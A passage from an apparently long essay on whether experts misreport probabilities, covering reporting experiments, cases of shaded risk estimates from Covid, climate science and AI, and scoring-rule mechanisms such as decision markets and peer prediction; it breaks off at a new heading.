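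Once they had some experience, reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time with six blue cores and 37% of the time with eight. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but reporters often lied even where honesty could have been an equilibrium. By contrast, people in Cai and Wang's experiment with biased advisers were more truthful than predicted. In this experiment, only 15% of reporters switched between conditions as the theory predicts, while about 41% mostly misreported in both and about 30% mostly told the truth in both.

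Evaluators penalised reporters more for wrongly reporting blue when lying was more common, but they should have penalised them less. A reporter who says blue before an orange core is revealed may have seen an orange shell and lied, in which case her evidence was right. With eight blue cores, evaluators gave such reporters a 30% chance of having had the informative urn, when the correct figure, given how often people lied, was 44%. With six, they said 35% and should have said 40%. Meloso and colleagues found this pattern consistent with evaluators treating an accurate report as a sign of honesty and an inaccurate one as a sign of lying.

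Because of the evaluators' mistake, lying helped reporters less than it would have with perfectly rational evaluators. With eight blue cores, lying still raised a reporter's expected rating by about 10 points out of 100. With six, telling the truth was better by about 2 points, which may have been too little for reporters to notice.

Meloso and colleagues tested whether distrust was causing the lies by recruiting 47 new participants as reporters and replacing the evaluators with a computer that believed every report. The share choosing the truthful plan rose from 49% to about 66% when there were six blue cores. Trust made no difference when there were eight, because a reporter who saw orange still expected that an orange report would probably be wrong.

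## Do experts on catastrophic risk overstate or understate it?

The tests that reveal biases in economists' forecasts need years of predictions and outcomes, which most experts on pandemics, ice sheets or artificial intelligence don't have. The best evidence about these experts is an admission that they adjusted a figure for their audience, because it concerns what they believed, but such admissions are rare. Sometimes a group's predictions keep missing in the same direction, which could be due to deliberate misreporting or honest error. Most often, a critic points out that an expert would gain from a high or low number, which shows only that the expert had a motive.

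### Fauci and the herd-immunity threshold

The clearest admission came from Anthony Fauci, director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases during the Covid pandemic. It was about the herd-immunity threshold, the share of the population that must be immune before an epidemic shrinks by itself. Fauci's figure was an estimate rather than a probability, but he used it to encourage people to get vaccinated.

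Early in the pandemic, Anthony Fauci cited the common estimate that herd immunity would require 60 to 70% of people to be immune, according to The Washington Times (2020). By late November 2020 he was saying 70 to 75%. He then told The New York Times that he had been watching polls on whether Americans would take a vaccine. Business Insider reported that he had said 70 to 75% when only about half would. When newer surveys put the share at 60% or more, he thought "I can nudge this up a bit" and went to 80 or 85%. He believed the real range was 70 to 90%, but added, "I'm not going to say 90 percent."

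Three days later, on CNN's *State of the Union* (2020), Dana Bash asked Fauci why he hadn't been straight with people. He answered that he had extrapolated from measles, which starts to break through when vaccination falls below 90%. The coronavirus spreads less easily, so he put its threshold a little lower, at up to 85%. When Bash asked again whether he had relied on polling, he said "it's a bit of that" and explained that he wanted to encourage vaccination.

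Knowing that a virus is less contagious than measles rules out only the highest herd immunity thresholds, so Fauci could choose between 75% and 85% on other grounds. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the threshold is 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune. A threshold of 75% means that R is 4, 85% means 6.7, and 90% means 10.

If he believed the range was 70 to 90%, then he reported only the bottom of it when he said 70 to 75%, which is misreporting by Singh and colleagues' definition. He presumably worried that people would give up on a target far above the share willing to be vaccinated. But some of the increase in his estimate may have been honest. According to a summary of the Times interview quoted in the Washington Examiner, he attributed the change partly to new science and partly to a feeling that the country was ready to hear what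 he really thought.

Outcomes could not have shown whether Fauci's estimates of the herd immunity threshold were sincere. Michigan Public (2021) reported that by May 2021 researchers were arguing about whether America would ever reach herd immunity, and some wanted the public to stop worrying about the threshold. Without Fauci's own account of why he raised his estimates, they would look like those of any scientist following the evidence.

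### Reticence about sea level

The NASA climate scientist James Hansen thought his colleagues were understating a catastrophe. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he recalls testifying in a carmakers' lawsuit against California's air regulator. He had said the sea would probably rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't, although he had sensed deep concern among scientists in conversations and emails.

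Hansen suspected that scientists benefited from being cautious in their claims. After John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate, the scientists who called him alarmist seemed to Hansen to gain authority and get research funding more easily. The US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund Hansen's research after he published a paper on the effects of burning fossil fuels.

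Hansen also recalls a conference in the late 1980s, soon after he had told Congress that greenhouse warming was under way. Participants told the journalist Richard Kerr that most of them would probably agree in a secret ballot, and that Hansen was saying things they were reluctant to say themselves. This comes close to an admission of misreporting, but the participants described keeping quiet, not giving a false figure. Kerr also selected the remarks, and Hansen repeated them to support his own position.

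The silent glaciologists may have been less sure than Hansen, who concedes that he couldn't prove they were reticent. His illustration assumed that melting ice sheets would add one centimetre to sea level from 2005 to 2015 and that this contribution would double every decade, for a total of 5.1 metres by 2095. A glaciologist could be very worried about the ice and still doubt that the doubling would continue for eighty years.

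In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues looked for a pattern of errors across studies that compared scientists' predictions with what later happened. Most of the predictions came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

| Prediction | What happened | Was the prediction too low? |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level, first IPCC report | Rose less than the median prediction | No, too high |
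| Temperature, first IPCC report | Rose less than predicted | No, too high |
| Sea level, 2001 report: under 2 mm a year | Rose 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Yes |
| Temperature, 2001 report | Rose 0.33°C in 16 years, in the upper part of the range | No, roughly right |
| Loss of Arctic summer sea ice, 2007 report | Faster than in any of the models | Yes |
| Heat absorbed by the upper ocean, 1963–2003 | 50% more than earlier calculations | Yes |

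Brysse and colleagues conclude that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". The table is weaker evidence for this than its number of rows suggests, because the errors are connected. Water expands as it warms, so underestimating the heat in the ocean also means underestimating sea level. The first report overestimated the rise in surface temperature, and later reports predicted it roughly correctly.

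Brysse and colleagues think scientists demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for dull ones. They find the same habit among geologists who resisted the idea that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, even though no industry or policy depended on that question. A scientist who demands too much evidence without realising it can honestly report a credence that is too low, which means that much of what Brysse and colleagues describe isn't shading either.

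Their interviews come closer to showing deliberate understatement. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that for many IPCC scenarios the scientists' best guesses were worse than the published figures. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC assessments, said each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He thought later authors had become more cautious after seeing industry vilify Ben Santer, the lead author of a 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity. But both men were describing colleagues' behaviour, and neither said he had changed a figure himself.

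An episode in 1992 shows that scientists had a motive to be cautious. NASA researchers warned in February that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of raising a false alarm, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. If experts are punished only for false alarms, an expert who cares about her reputation has a reason to state a lower probability than she believes.

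Experts can also understate a danger by leaving something out. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, excluding any rapid change in the flow of the ice sheets. The report stated this exclusion, but journalists still wrote that the forecast had fallen since 2001. Several of the scientists responsible told Brysse and colleagues that the exclusion was the best judgment possible at the time. Hansen quotes one of them, Richard Alley, as saying they didn't know enough to give an answer. If so, they reported honestly, even though many readers mistook the partial figure for a complete projection.

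A 2019 post on the climate science blog RealClimate rejects the theory of least drama. Its author thinks the examples show that scientists prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe, and that they should state more clearly what their predictions depend on. The post also warns that the theory lets people dismiss any scientist who disputes an exciting doomsday scenario. For example, someone who expects the sea to rise by five metres can claim that a glaciologist who predicts half a metre privately agrees with him.

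### The charge of alarmism

Sceptics of climate science have long made the opposite accusation, that scientists exaggerate to attract funding and media attention. They often quote the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who wrote that scientists have to offer "scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. In the full passage, which Brysse and colleagues reprint, Schneider describes a conflict between the duty to tell the whole truth and the need to win public support. He says each scientist must find a balance between being effective and being honest, and hopes that this means being both. The passage is good evidence that scientists feel tempted to leave out their doubts, but it isn't evidence that Schneider ever misreported an estimate.

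The funding argument is weak by itself, since Hansen thought that research money went to the scientists who played the danger down. Brysse and colleagues also concluded that scientists understate climate change, even though they were partly funded by a research programme backed by the oil company BP.

The accusation reappeared in July 2025, when the US Department of Energy published a report by five scientists known for disputing mainstream views. They argued that oversensitive models and implausible emissions scenarios had exaggerated future warming. Two months later, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases had become even stronger. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026) treats the two reports as an example of "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions.

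The Energy Department's authors saw no economic case for controlling emissions if doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by less than 2°C. Above 4.5°C, they thought immediate and aggressive controls would become more imperative. They also noted that climate models' estimates of this warming range from 1.8°C to 5.7°C, so an expert could support almost any policy by choosing a figure from that range.

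Manski points to how the two institutions chose their authors. The department appointed only contrarians, and the Academies appointed none. The Academies' committee also had to answer a yes-or-no question, whether emissions endanger health and welfare, and it didn't discuss what reducing them would cost. Manski doesn't show that anyone misreported their beliefs, and the reports would have conflicted even if all 21 authors wrote exactly what they believed, because the choice of authors largely settled the conclusions. A government that suspects exaggeration should therefore ask who picked the panel as well as whether its members are honest.

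### Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, has publicly given two figures for the risk that AI poses to human existence. In 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He added that 10 to 20% was a plausible figure after allowing for the opinions of everyone he knew. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the campaigning book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the higher figure without the adjusted one.

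Hinton would be shading his estimate if he still believed 50%, but not if his colleagues' disagreement had changed his mind. His words fit either reading. He said "I actually think" about the 50% figure, which suggests it was his belief. But he also said the lower figure took others' opinions into account, as someone who defers to peers would do.

Deference could explain the 15%, but only if he gives his colleagues a lot of weight. Suppose his own analysis points to 50% and theirs average 5%. To arrive at 15%, he would have to weight his own analysis at about 22%. He can't have taken a plain average with equal weights, because that would give at least 25% even if his colleagues thought the risk was zero.

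An expert who honestly defers to her colleagues can mislead a government that doesn't know she has done so. Suppose a government consults five experts, one whose own analysis points to 50% and four who believe 5%. The average is 14%. If the worried expert adjusts her estimate to 14% before reporting and the others don't change theirs, the average falls to 6.8%, because the government has counted the four colleagues' opinions twice. If it takes the precaution only above 10%, it would then not take it. Asking each expert for two estimates, one from their own analysis and one adjusted for their colleagues' views, would solve this. It would also give the worried expert less reason to hide her higher number.

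In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). He was responding to someone else's figure, so the remark doesn't show whether his own analysis had changed.

### Warnings from inside the laboratories

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as intended) at the AI company Anthropic. He publicly supported another researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control.

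Some people called this statement a disastrous public relations mistake. Others called it "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of two trillion dollars. The two groups disagreed about whether frightening people would help the company.

Other interests can also push experts to either overstate or understate the risk. A warning can make a product sound powerful or bring money to safety research. When hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement in 2023 calling extinction from AI a global priority, some newspapers suggested that they wanted publicity, or rules that would favour established companies. But companies also have reasons to play the risk down. According to TechSpot, Hinton says the big ones are lobbying for less regulation. A researcher may also fear seeming hysterical to her colleagues if she gives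 a high number, or complacent if she gives a low one. Since people can find a motive for almost any figure, a motive alone is weak evidence of whether the figure is honest.

Hubinger's estimate was also not unusual for the field. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended academic AI conferences, in which 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the chance might be 5% or 50% and nobody had a good estimate. These figures make it less likely that Hubinger invented his estimate for the share sale, though they don't show that he believes it. High estimates may be common among safety researchers partly because people who think AI is dangerous choose that work.

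Differences between experts' numbers are poor evidence of strategic misreporting because the experts often answer different questions. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in the same period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which needn't mean extinction. If Christiano had given one figure to a newspaper and the other to a government, someone who overlooked the wording might have accused him of strategic misreporting.

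### How to detect shading without an outcome

Fauci's admission, the remarks to Kerr and Hinton's explanation all involve people who publicly said something less alarming than they might have. These cases don't establish that experts usually understate catastrophic risk, because an expert may find it easier to admit that she spoke too cautiously than that she frightened people with a number she didn't believe.

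The participants who spoke to Kerr suggested a better test when they imagined a secret ballot. Suppose a researcher asks 200 experts for the probability of a catastrophe. She tells a randomly chosen half that she will publish their answers with their names, and the other half answer anonymously. If the named experts average 10% and the anonymous ones 16%, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, being named has changed what experts report. Asking the same people both ways would show which experts changed their answers, though some might repeat their first answer to be consistent. The 2022 survey can't be compared with the public estimates in this way, because different people answered and the questions differed.

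Anonymity removes the fear of embarrassment, but an expert who wants the government to ban a technology can exaggerate its risk just as easily. To test for this, the researcher could tell half of the experts that officials will see the group's answer before deciding, and the other half that officials will see it only afterwards. A difference between the two halves' estimates would suggest that experts were trying to influence the decision, provided both halves took equal care.

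Private records can also help reveal misreporting. If an expert writes 30% in her working notes and tells a newspaper 10% the same afternoon, the difference suggests that she understated the risk in public. Emails to colleagues are less reliable evidence, since she may want to impress them too.

A job change could help to identify shading among economists, but it is harder to interpret if the expert's beliefs change too. When Hinton retired from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely (Fortune, 2023), he also said that he had recently changed his views about AI. His later public warnings could therefore reflect his new freedom, his new beliefs or both. Researchers who changed jobs for reasons unrelated to their opinions about risk, such as family, would provide a clearer comparison.

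Finally, a researcher could ask about the steps that an expert thinks must come before a catastrophe. Suppose she publicly gives a 15% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2036, and says this could happen only if AI systems could first run a large company without human help. If she privately gives an 8% chance that they will be able to do that by 2036, her 15% is too high by her own reasoning. She may have exaggerated it, or she may never have compared the two numbers. The researcher could point out the conflict and ask her to revise her figures in private, which would help show which explanation is right.

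## Can payment for accuracy keep an expert honest when the forecast changes the decision?

A government could try to keep its adviser honest by charging her enough for inaccuracy to outweigh her stake in the decision. Suppose a hydrologist will earn 9,000 euros for supervising the work if the government builds a flood barrier. She thinks the probability of a flood is 7%, and the government will build if she says 10%. Saying 10% instead of 7% raises her expected quadratic loss by 0.03², or 0.0009. The government would therefore have to charge her more than 10 million euros per unit of quadratic loss for the exaggeration to cost her more than the 9,000 euros she would earn.

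With a multiplier that large, even an honest adviser could lose millions. If she truthfully says 7% and the flood comes, she owes 0.93² times 10 million, or about 8.6 million euros. The government could pay her 10 million in advance so that she never loses money overall, but she would then keep about 9.3 million on average, almost the price of the barrier. The adviser in the original example had a stake of 4 million because she counted the loss from a flood double. Keeping her honest would require a multiplier of more than 4.4 billion.

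The price of honesty also depends on how far the hydrologist's credence is from the threshold:

| Credence | Exaggeration needed to reach 10% | Multiplier that offsets 9,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 points | 1.1 million |
| 4% | 6 points | 2.5 million |
| 7% | 3 points | 10 million |
| 9% | 1 point | 90 million |
| 9.9% | 0.1 points | 9 billion |

No multiplier is large enough to keep the expert honest at every credence, because a credence can always be closer to 10%. But exaggeration does little harm near that threshold. If the probability is 9.9%, the barrier costs 10 million euros and prevents an expected loss of 9.9 million, so building it wastes only 100,000 on average. At 1% it would waste 9 million. The further the credence is below 10%, the more an exaggeration would waste, but the smaller the multiplier needed to prevent it. With a multiplier of 10 million, any remaining exaggeration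 would cost the government at most 3 million euros in expectation.

### Cancelling the stake

Boutilier proposes a cheaper method, which is to remove the stake before paying for accuracy. An adviser cares about her *net score*, the payment plus whatever she gains from the decision:

S(r, x) = C(r, x) + B(r, x)

Here r is her report, x is the outcome, C is the payment, and B is the value to her of the decision that her report leads to. She has no reason to misreport if S, the sum of C and B, is a proper scoring rule. So the government can set the payment by choosing any proper scoring rule and subtracting B. Boutilier calls this payment a *compensation rule*.

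For the hydrologist, this means deducting 9,000 euros from her pay if the government builds the barrier. She then gains nothing from its construction, so honesty is her best choice even with a multiplier of 1,000 euros, although saying 10% instead of 7% would cost her only 90 cents.

The rule is much harder to apply to the adviser who counts a flood as a loss of 200 million. If the government builds the barrier and the river floods, she thinks the barrier was worth 190 million more than it cost. If the river doesn't flood, she thinks the government wasted 10 million. To cancel her stake, the government would have to charge her 190 million in the first case and pay her 10 million in the second. If her credence in a flood is 7%, she would expect to pay 4 million on balance, exactly what she expects to gain by exaggerating. But hardly any adviser could pay 190 million, and few governments would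 fine an adviser whose forecast had helped save a town.

The adviser must also be willing to take part. If the government would build the barrier without the hydrologist's advice, she can earn 9,000 euros by keeping quiet, so the fee for an honest forecast of 7% has to make up for that. Boutilier notes that an employer can avoid this problem by requiring employees to forecast. Otherwise, a decision-maker does better with experts who have small stakes or who want much the same decisions as the decision-maker. Paying several self-interested experts in a market doesn't seem to spread the cost, because in Boutilier's sketch the subsidy grows in proportion to the number of experts.

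### A stake the government only partly knows

The government can subtract the adviser's stake only if it knows what the stake is, and it can't rely on the adviser to reveal it. Boutilier mentions preliminary results with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that a decision-maker who always takes the option that looks best can't generally get honest answers about both the stake and the forecast.

Suppose the government knows what each decision is worth to the expert to within a range of width δ, and uses the midpoint of each range. Boutilier proves that she can then gain at most δ by misreporting, or 2δ if the government's estimates are less consistent, for example too high for one decision and too low for another. With a quadratic loss and a multiplier of K, she would shift her report by at most √(δ/K) to gain δ. If δ is 9,000 euros and K is 10 million, that allows a shift of up to three percentage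 points. Knowing a stake of 4 million euros to within 9,000 therefore protects the government no better than ignoring a stake of 9,000.

The government can save money by making the penalty steep only around the threshold, as Boutilier recommends, because misreporting elsewhere doesn't change the decision. For example, it could treat any report of 10% or more as a bet in which the hydrologist wins 270,000 euros if the flood comes and loses 30,000 if it doesn't. The bet is fair at 10%, but at 7% she expects to lose 9,000, which cancels her stake in the decision. Her largest possible loss is 30,000 euros, compared with 8.6 million under the quadratic loss. However, she no longer has any reason to distinguish 1% from 6%.

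Another option is to keep the threshold secret. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Each percentage point she adds to her forecast then raises the chance of a barrier by ten percentage points, which is worth 900 euros to her. With a multiplier of 10 million, she does best to exaggerate by 0.45 percentage points. Secrecy reduces her incentive to misreport but doesn't eliminate it, and a government that has to publish its criteria would find it difficult to keep the threshold secret.

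### Steering the choice

In the example so far, the government could use the river gauge to check whether a flood came, regardless of what it had decided. If it can observe the outcome of only the option it chooses, even an adviser with no stake in the decision itself may have a reason to mislead it.

Suppose the government is choosing between two designs for a floodgate and will install only one. An adviser believes design A has a 60% chance of working and design B has a 1% chance. If she reports these probabilities honestly, the government installs A, and her expected quadratic loss is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If she instead reports 0% for A and 1% for B, the government installs B, and her expected loss is only 0.0099. She does better by steering the government towards the worse design because she is almost certain it will fail.

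Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision rules and decision markets*, found a remedy for a single adviser. If she gives the chosen option a probability p of success, the government pays her 2p − p² when it succeeds and −p² when it fails. This is the same as charging her the quadratic loss and adding a bonus of 1 for success. If she is honest, she expects p², which is 0.36 for design A and 0.0001 for design B, so she wants the government to install the better gate. She can still misstate the rejected design's chances without penalty if the government would reject it anyway, because no outcome will test that forecast. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, worked out which payments keep a single adviser honest for any way of turning forecasts into decisions, including random ones.

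Payment for accuracy fails in a *decision market*, where experts take turns forecasting the result of each option and the organiser pays each one for improving on the previous forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If she says so, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she has not improved the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, which she considers the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

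Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can prevent misreporting if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues proved that a market can give experts a strict incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The organiser then divides each score by the probability of choosing the option it relates to. If a company has a 1% chance of choosing solar, the organiser multiplies the scores for solar by 100. This offsets the low chance that solar is chosen, so an expert expects to earn the same from correcting the solar forecast however likely the company is to choose solar.

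Choosing at random keeps experts honest only with the right payments. Chen and Kash give an example in which the decision-maker chooses options in proportion to their forecast chances of success, and pays by a rule that would keep a single expert honest. Suppose the market's current forecasts for two options, 80% and 70%, are correct. A trader who agrees with them can still profit by changing both to 75%, so the decision-maker can no longer tell which option is better.

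Choosing at random is a problem when an option could be catastrophic. Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow an experiment that might release a deadly virus. To get honest forecasts of the experiment's outcome, it would sometimes have to allow the experiment even after every expert had warned against it. It could reduce the chance of this to one in a million, but would then have to multiply the scores for those forecasts by a million, turning a 100-euro difference in payment into 100 million euros. Chen and colleagues prove that the organiser's worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Experts would also have to believe that the government would go through with the experiment if the lottery selected it.

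The government can avoid the lottery by asking a single adviser which option to choose, rather than for a forecast of each. Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that this works for many kinds of preferences, including those of a decision-maker who wants the best result on average. One way is to give the adviser a share of the result. If the hydrologist had to bear 0.3% of what the government spends on the barrier or loses to an unprevented flood, she would face the same incentive as in the bet at 10%. But they assume that the adviser has no stake of her own. At a credence of 7%, the adviser with a stake of 4 million would have to bear 133% of the government's costs before she stopped recommending the barrier.

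*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests paying experts to forecast something observable that is related to each option's results. For the two floodgates, the government could build scale models of both and pay the adviser based on how accurately she predicts their performance. Her pay then doesn't depend on which gate the government installs, so the government can always choose the better one, although it learns only as much about the real gates as can be learned from the models.

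### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can also change the probability of the event directly. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that an expert may then misreport to make the event easier to predict. In one of Chan's models, the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, as when people who expect inflation buy early and push prices up.

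Suppose a bank has a 7% chance of failing, but worried depositors will move that chance a tenth of the way towards whatever an adviser announces. If she says 7%, it stays at 7%. But under the quadratic loss, she does best to announce 1.6%, which lowers the true chance only to about 6.5%. The lower probability makes the outcome more predictable, and this gain outweighs the penalty for her inaccuracy. If the chance of failure were 70%, she would exaggerate it to 72.5%. Strictly proper scoring rules normally make honesty the only best report, but Chan proves that none of them removes the incentive to misreport in this model, except when the probability is 0, 50% or 100%.

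Experts shade their forecasts in the opposite direction if confident forecasts make the outcome less certain. For example, voters may stay at home if a forecaster says their candidate is almost sure to win. In Chan's simulations of this case, experts overstated the probabilities of unlikely events and understated those of likely ones. A government therefore can't correct the forecast unless it knows how people will react.

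It may not be obvious which forecast is honest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a forecast as honest if it matches what the expert believes after announcing it. In their example, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and its readers react so that 10%, 60% or 90% would each be accurate if published. Under the quadratic loss, the forecaster has no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, since the expected loss is 0.09 for both, although announcing 90% would probably ruin the bank. The forecaster could reduce the expected loss to 0.054 by announcing that a run is certain, although the chance of a run would then be 94.6%.

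Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never an honest one. They also show that the error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times how much the expert gains from a more predictable world, divided by how sharply the scoring rule punishes inaccuracy. If the event has two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a suitable rule can make the error as small as the organiser likes. No rule can do this when there are three or more outcomes, as when a bank might survive, fail or need a rescue.

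Warnings about catastrophes can also prevent them. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. If a forecaster predicts many cases, the government imposes social distancing and there are few. If she predicts few, the government does nothing and there are many. She can't be right with a single number, but she can be right by predicting many cases without distancing and few with it.

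Such conditional forecasts solve the problem only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the government's choice, which isn't the case if a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home without being told to. They also bring back the problem of the two floodgates, since the government will see what happens under only one policy. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail here too. In one of their solutions, which resembles Othman and Sandholm's bonus for success, the government pays the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the government, and adds a proper score on a suitable scale.

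Chan's remedy is to pay the expert a fixed salary instead of paying for accuracy, and to penalize her if an audit finds that she misreported. This works in the model because a larger misreport is more likely to fail the audit. But Chan acknowledges that, in practice, an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as an accurate one.

### Advisers who dislike risk

The calculations so far assume that an adviser cares only about her average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and will receive 100 minus 100 times the quadratic loss. If she says 75%, she gets 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. If she says 50%, she gets 75 either way, so a sufficiently cautious analyst will say 50%.

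Caution of this kind pulls every report towards 50%, so it makes an adviser overstate a rare danger. Liu and Saona measure it with exponential utility, in which the value of a payment s is −e^(−θs) and a larger θ means more caution. Under a quadratic loss with multiplier K, an adviser with credence p then does best to choose r so that

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × e^(θK(1 − 2r))

An adviser with no stake in the decision and a credence of 7% says 10% if θK is about 0.49. When K is 10 million, that takes very little caution, no more than that of someone who would accept 4.4 million euros for certain instead of a coin toss for 10 million. The multiplier meant to stop the hydrologist from exaggerating could therefore make this adviser exaggerate by the same three points.

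If the government knows θ, it can correct for this by choosing payments whose value to her, rather than their amount in euros, follows a proper scoring rule. If it doesn't, it might look for a rule that works for everyone. Liu and Saona prove that when payments depend only on the report and the outcome, a rule that keeps advisers honest at every degree of caution can reward them only for saying which outcome is more likely. (Reports of exactly 0 or 100% are a minor exception.) Such a rule pays an adviser who reports a 1% chance of a flood the same as one who reports a 40% chance.

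Lotteries offer a way around this. Liu and Saona cite work by Lambert showing that an organiser can obtain exact probabilities by making the chance of winning a fixed prize depend on the report. The adviser either wins the prize or doesn't, so she wants the best chance of winning. But if that chance is 1 minus the quadratic loss, saying 10% instead of 7% lowers it by only 0.0009. Even if she isn't risk-averse, the prize has to exceed 10 million euros to offset a stake of 9,000 euros.

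The government also has to motivate the adviser to do research, and this can conflict with getting her to report her exact probability. Liu and Saona looked for the rule that gives the strongest incentive to do research when payments have fixed upper and lower limits. For an event with two outcomes, one of the best rules bases payments only on the outcome and on whether the report is above or below the probability that everybody started with. If that was 5%, an adviser whose research led her to 7% would be paid the same if she said 10%, so even the smallest stake in the decision could tempt her to do so.

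## How can an estimate be rewarded when the outcome will never be observed?

The payments discussed so far depend on something the organiser can observe, such as a river gauge reading or the performance of a scale model. For a catastrophe, there may be nothing to observe, and the possible remedies depend on the reason.

If the catastrophe kills everyone, nobody will be left to pay or be paid. Under the quadratic loss, an expert is penalised only if the world survives, and a report of r then loses her r². She does best to report zero, whatever she believes. The organiser could instead pay her now and ask for the money back later if the world survives. An expert who sees a 2% chance of extinction within ten years should agree to repay about 1,020 euros for every 1,000 she receives, plus ordinary interest. But a small disagreement about the interest rate would change the repayment by more than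 those 20 euros.

If the outcome is far in the future, the expert may not live to see it. Even if she does, a reward that far away is a weak incentive. At 5% interest, a million euros paid in 75 years is worth about 26,000 today.

The question may also be counterfactual because the government took the precaution, as with the laboratory it closed for fear of a leak. An expert who exaggerates enough to get a precaution taken also prevents anyone from checking her estimate. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe a similar problem with an admissions committee member who can veto applicants, since her no vote guarantees an outcome that agrees with her.

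### Scoring a report against a colleague's

Miller and colleagues' solution, *peer prediction*, works the same way whatever the reason for the missing outcome. It pays an expert according to how her report relates to other experts' reports instead of the outcome. (Reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting another group's median forecast, is one form of it.) In Miller and colleagues' version, the expert reports only what her own evidence indicates. The organiser works out how likely another expert is to report the same thing, then uses a proper scoring rule to score that probability against the other expert's actual report.

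Suppose two analysts separately study a new technology. They and the organiser initially think there is a 30% chance that the risk is high. Each analyst's evidence has an 80% chance of being alarming if the risk is high and a 20% chance if it is low. An analyst with alarming evidence should raise her probability of high risk to 63.2%. The chance that her colleague's evidence is also alarming is then

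0.632 × 0.8 + 0.368 × 0.2 = 0.579

If her evidence is reassuring, her probability of high risk falls to 9.7%, and the chance that her colleague's evidence is alarming is 0.258.

When she says "alarming", the organiser enters a forecast of 0.579 that her colleague will also say "alarming". When she says "reassuring", the organiser enters 0.258. Under the quadratic loss, a wrong forecast raises her expected loss by the square of the error. If her colleague is honest, misreporting alarming evidence as reassuring therefore raises her expected loss by (0.579 − 0.258)², or 0.103, times the payment scale. At a scale of 100,000 euros, that is 10,300 euros. She doesn't have to do this arithmetic herself, as long as she trusts the organiser to do it properly.

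A scale of about 87,000 euros would offset a stake of 9,000. The hydrologist with the same stake needed a scale of 10 million, because she could secure the barrier by exaggerating by only three percentage points. The analyst has to choose between two words, so she can't exaggerate slightly. But the organiser also learns less from her, and lying becomes cheaper as the danger becomes rarer:

| Initial chance of high risk | Colleague alarmed, if her evidence is alarming | Colleague alarmed, if her evidence is reassuring | Cost of lying, as a share of the scale | Scale that offsets 9,000 euros |
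|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57.9% | 25.8% | 0.103 | 87,000 |
| 10% | 38.5% | 21.6% | 0.028 | 317,000 |
| 1% | 22.3% | 20.2% | 0.0005 | 19 million |

When high risk is very unlikely, alarming evidence is usually a false alarm. An expert who sees it therefore learns little about what her colleague has seen, and the organiser enters almost the same forecast whichever word she uses.

### When everyone gives the same answer

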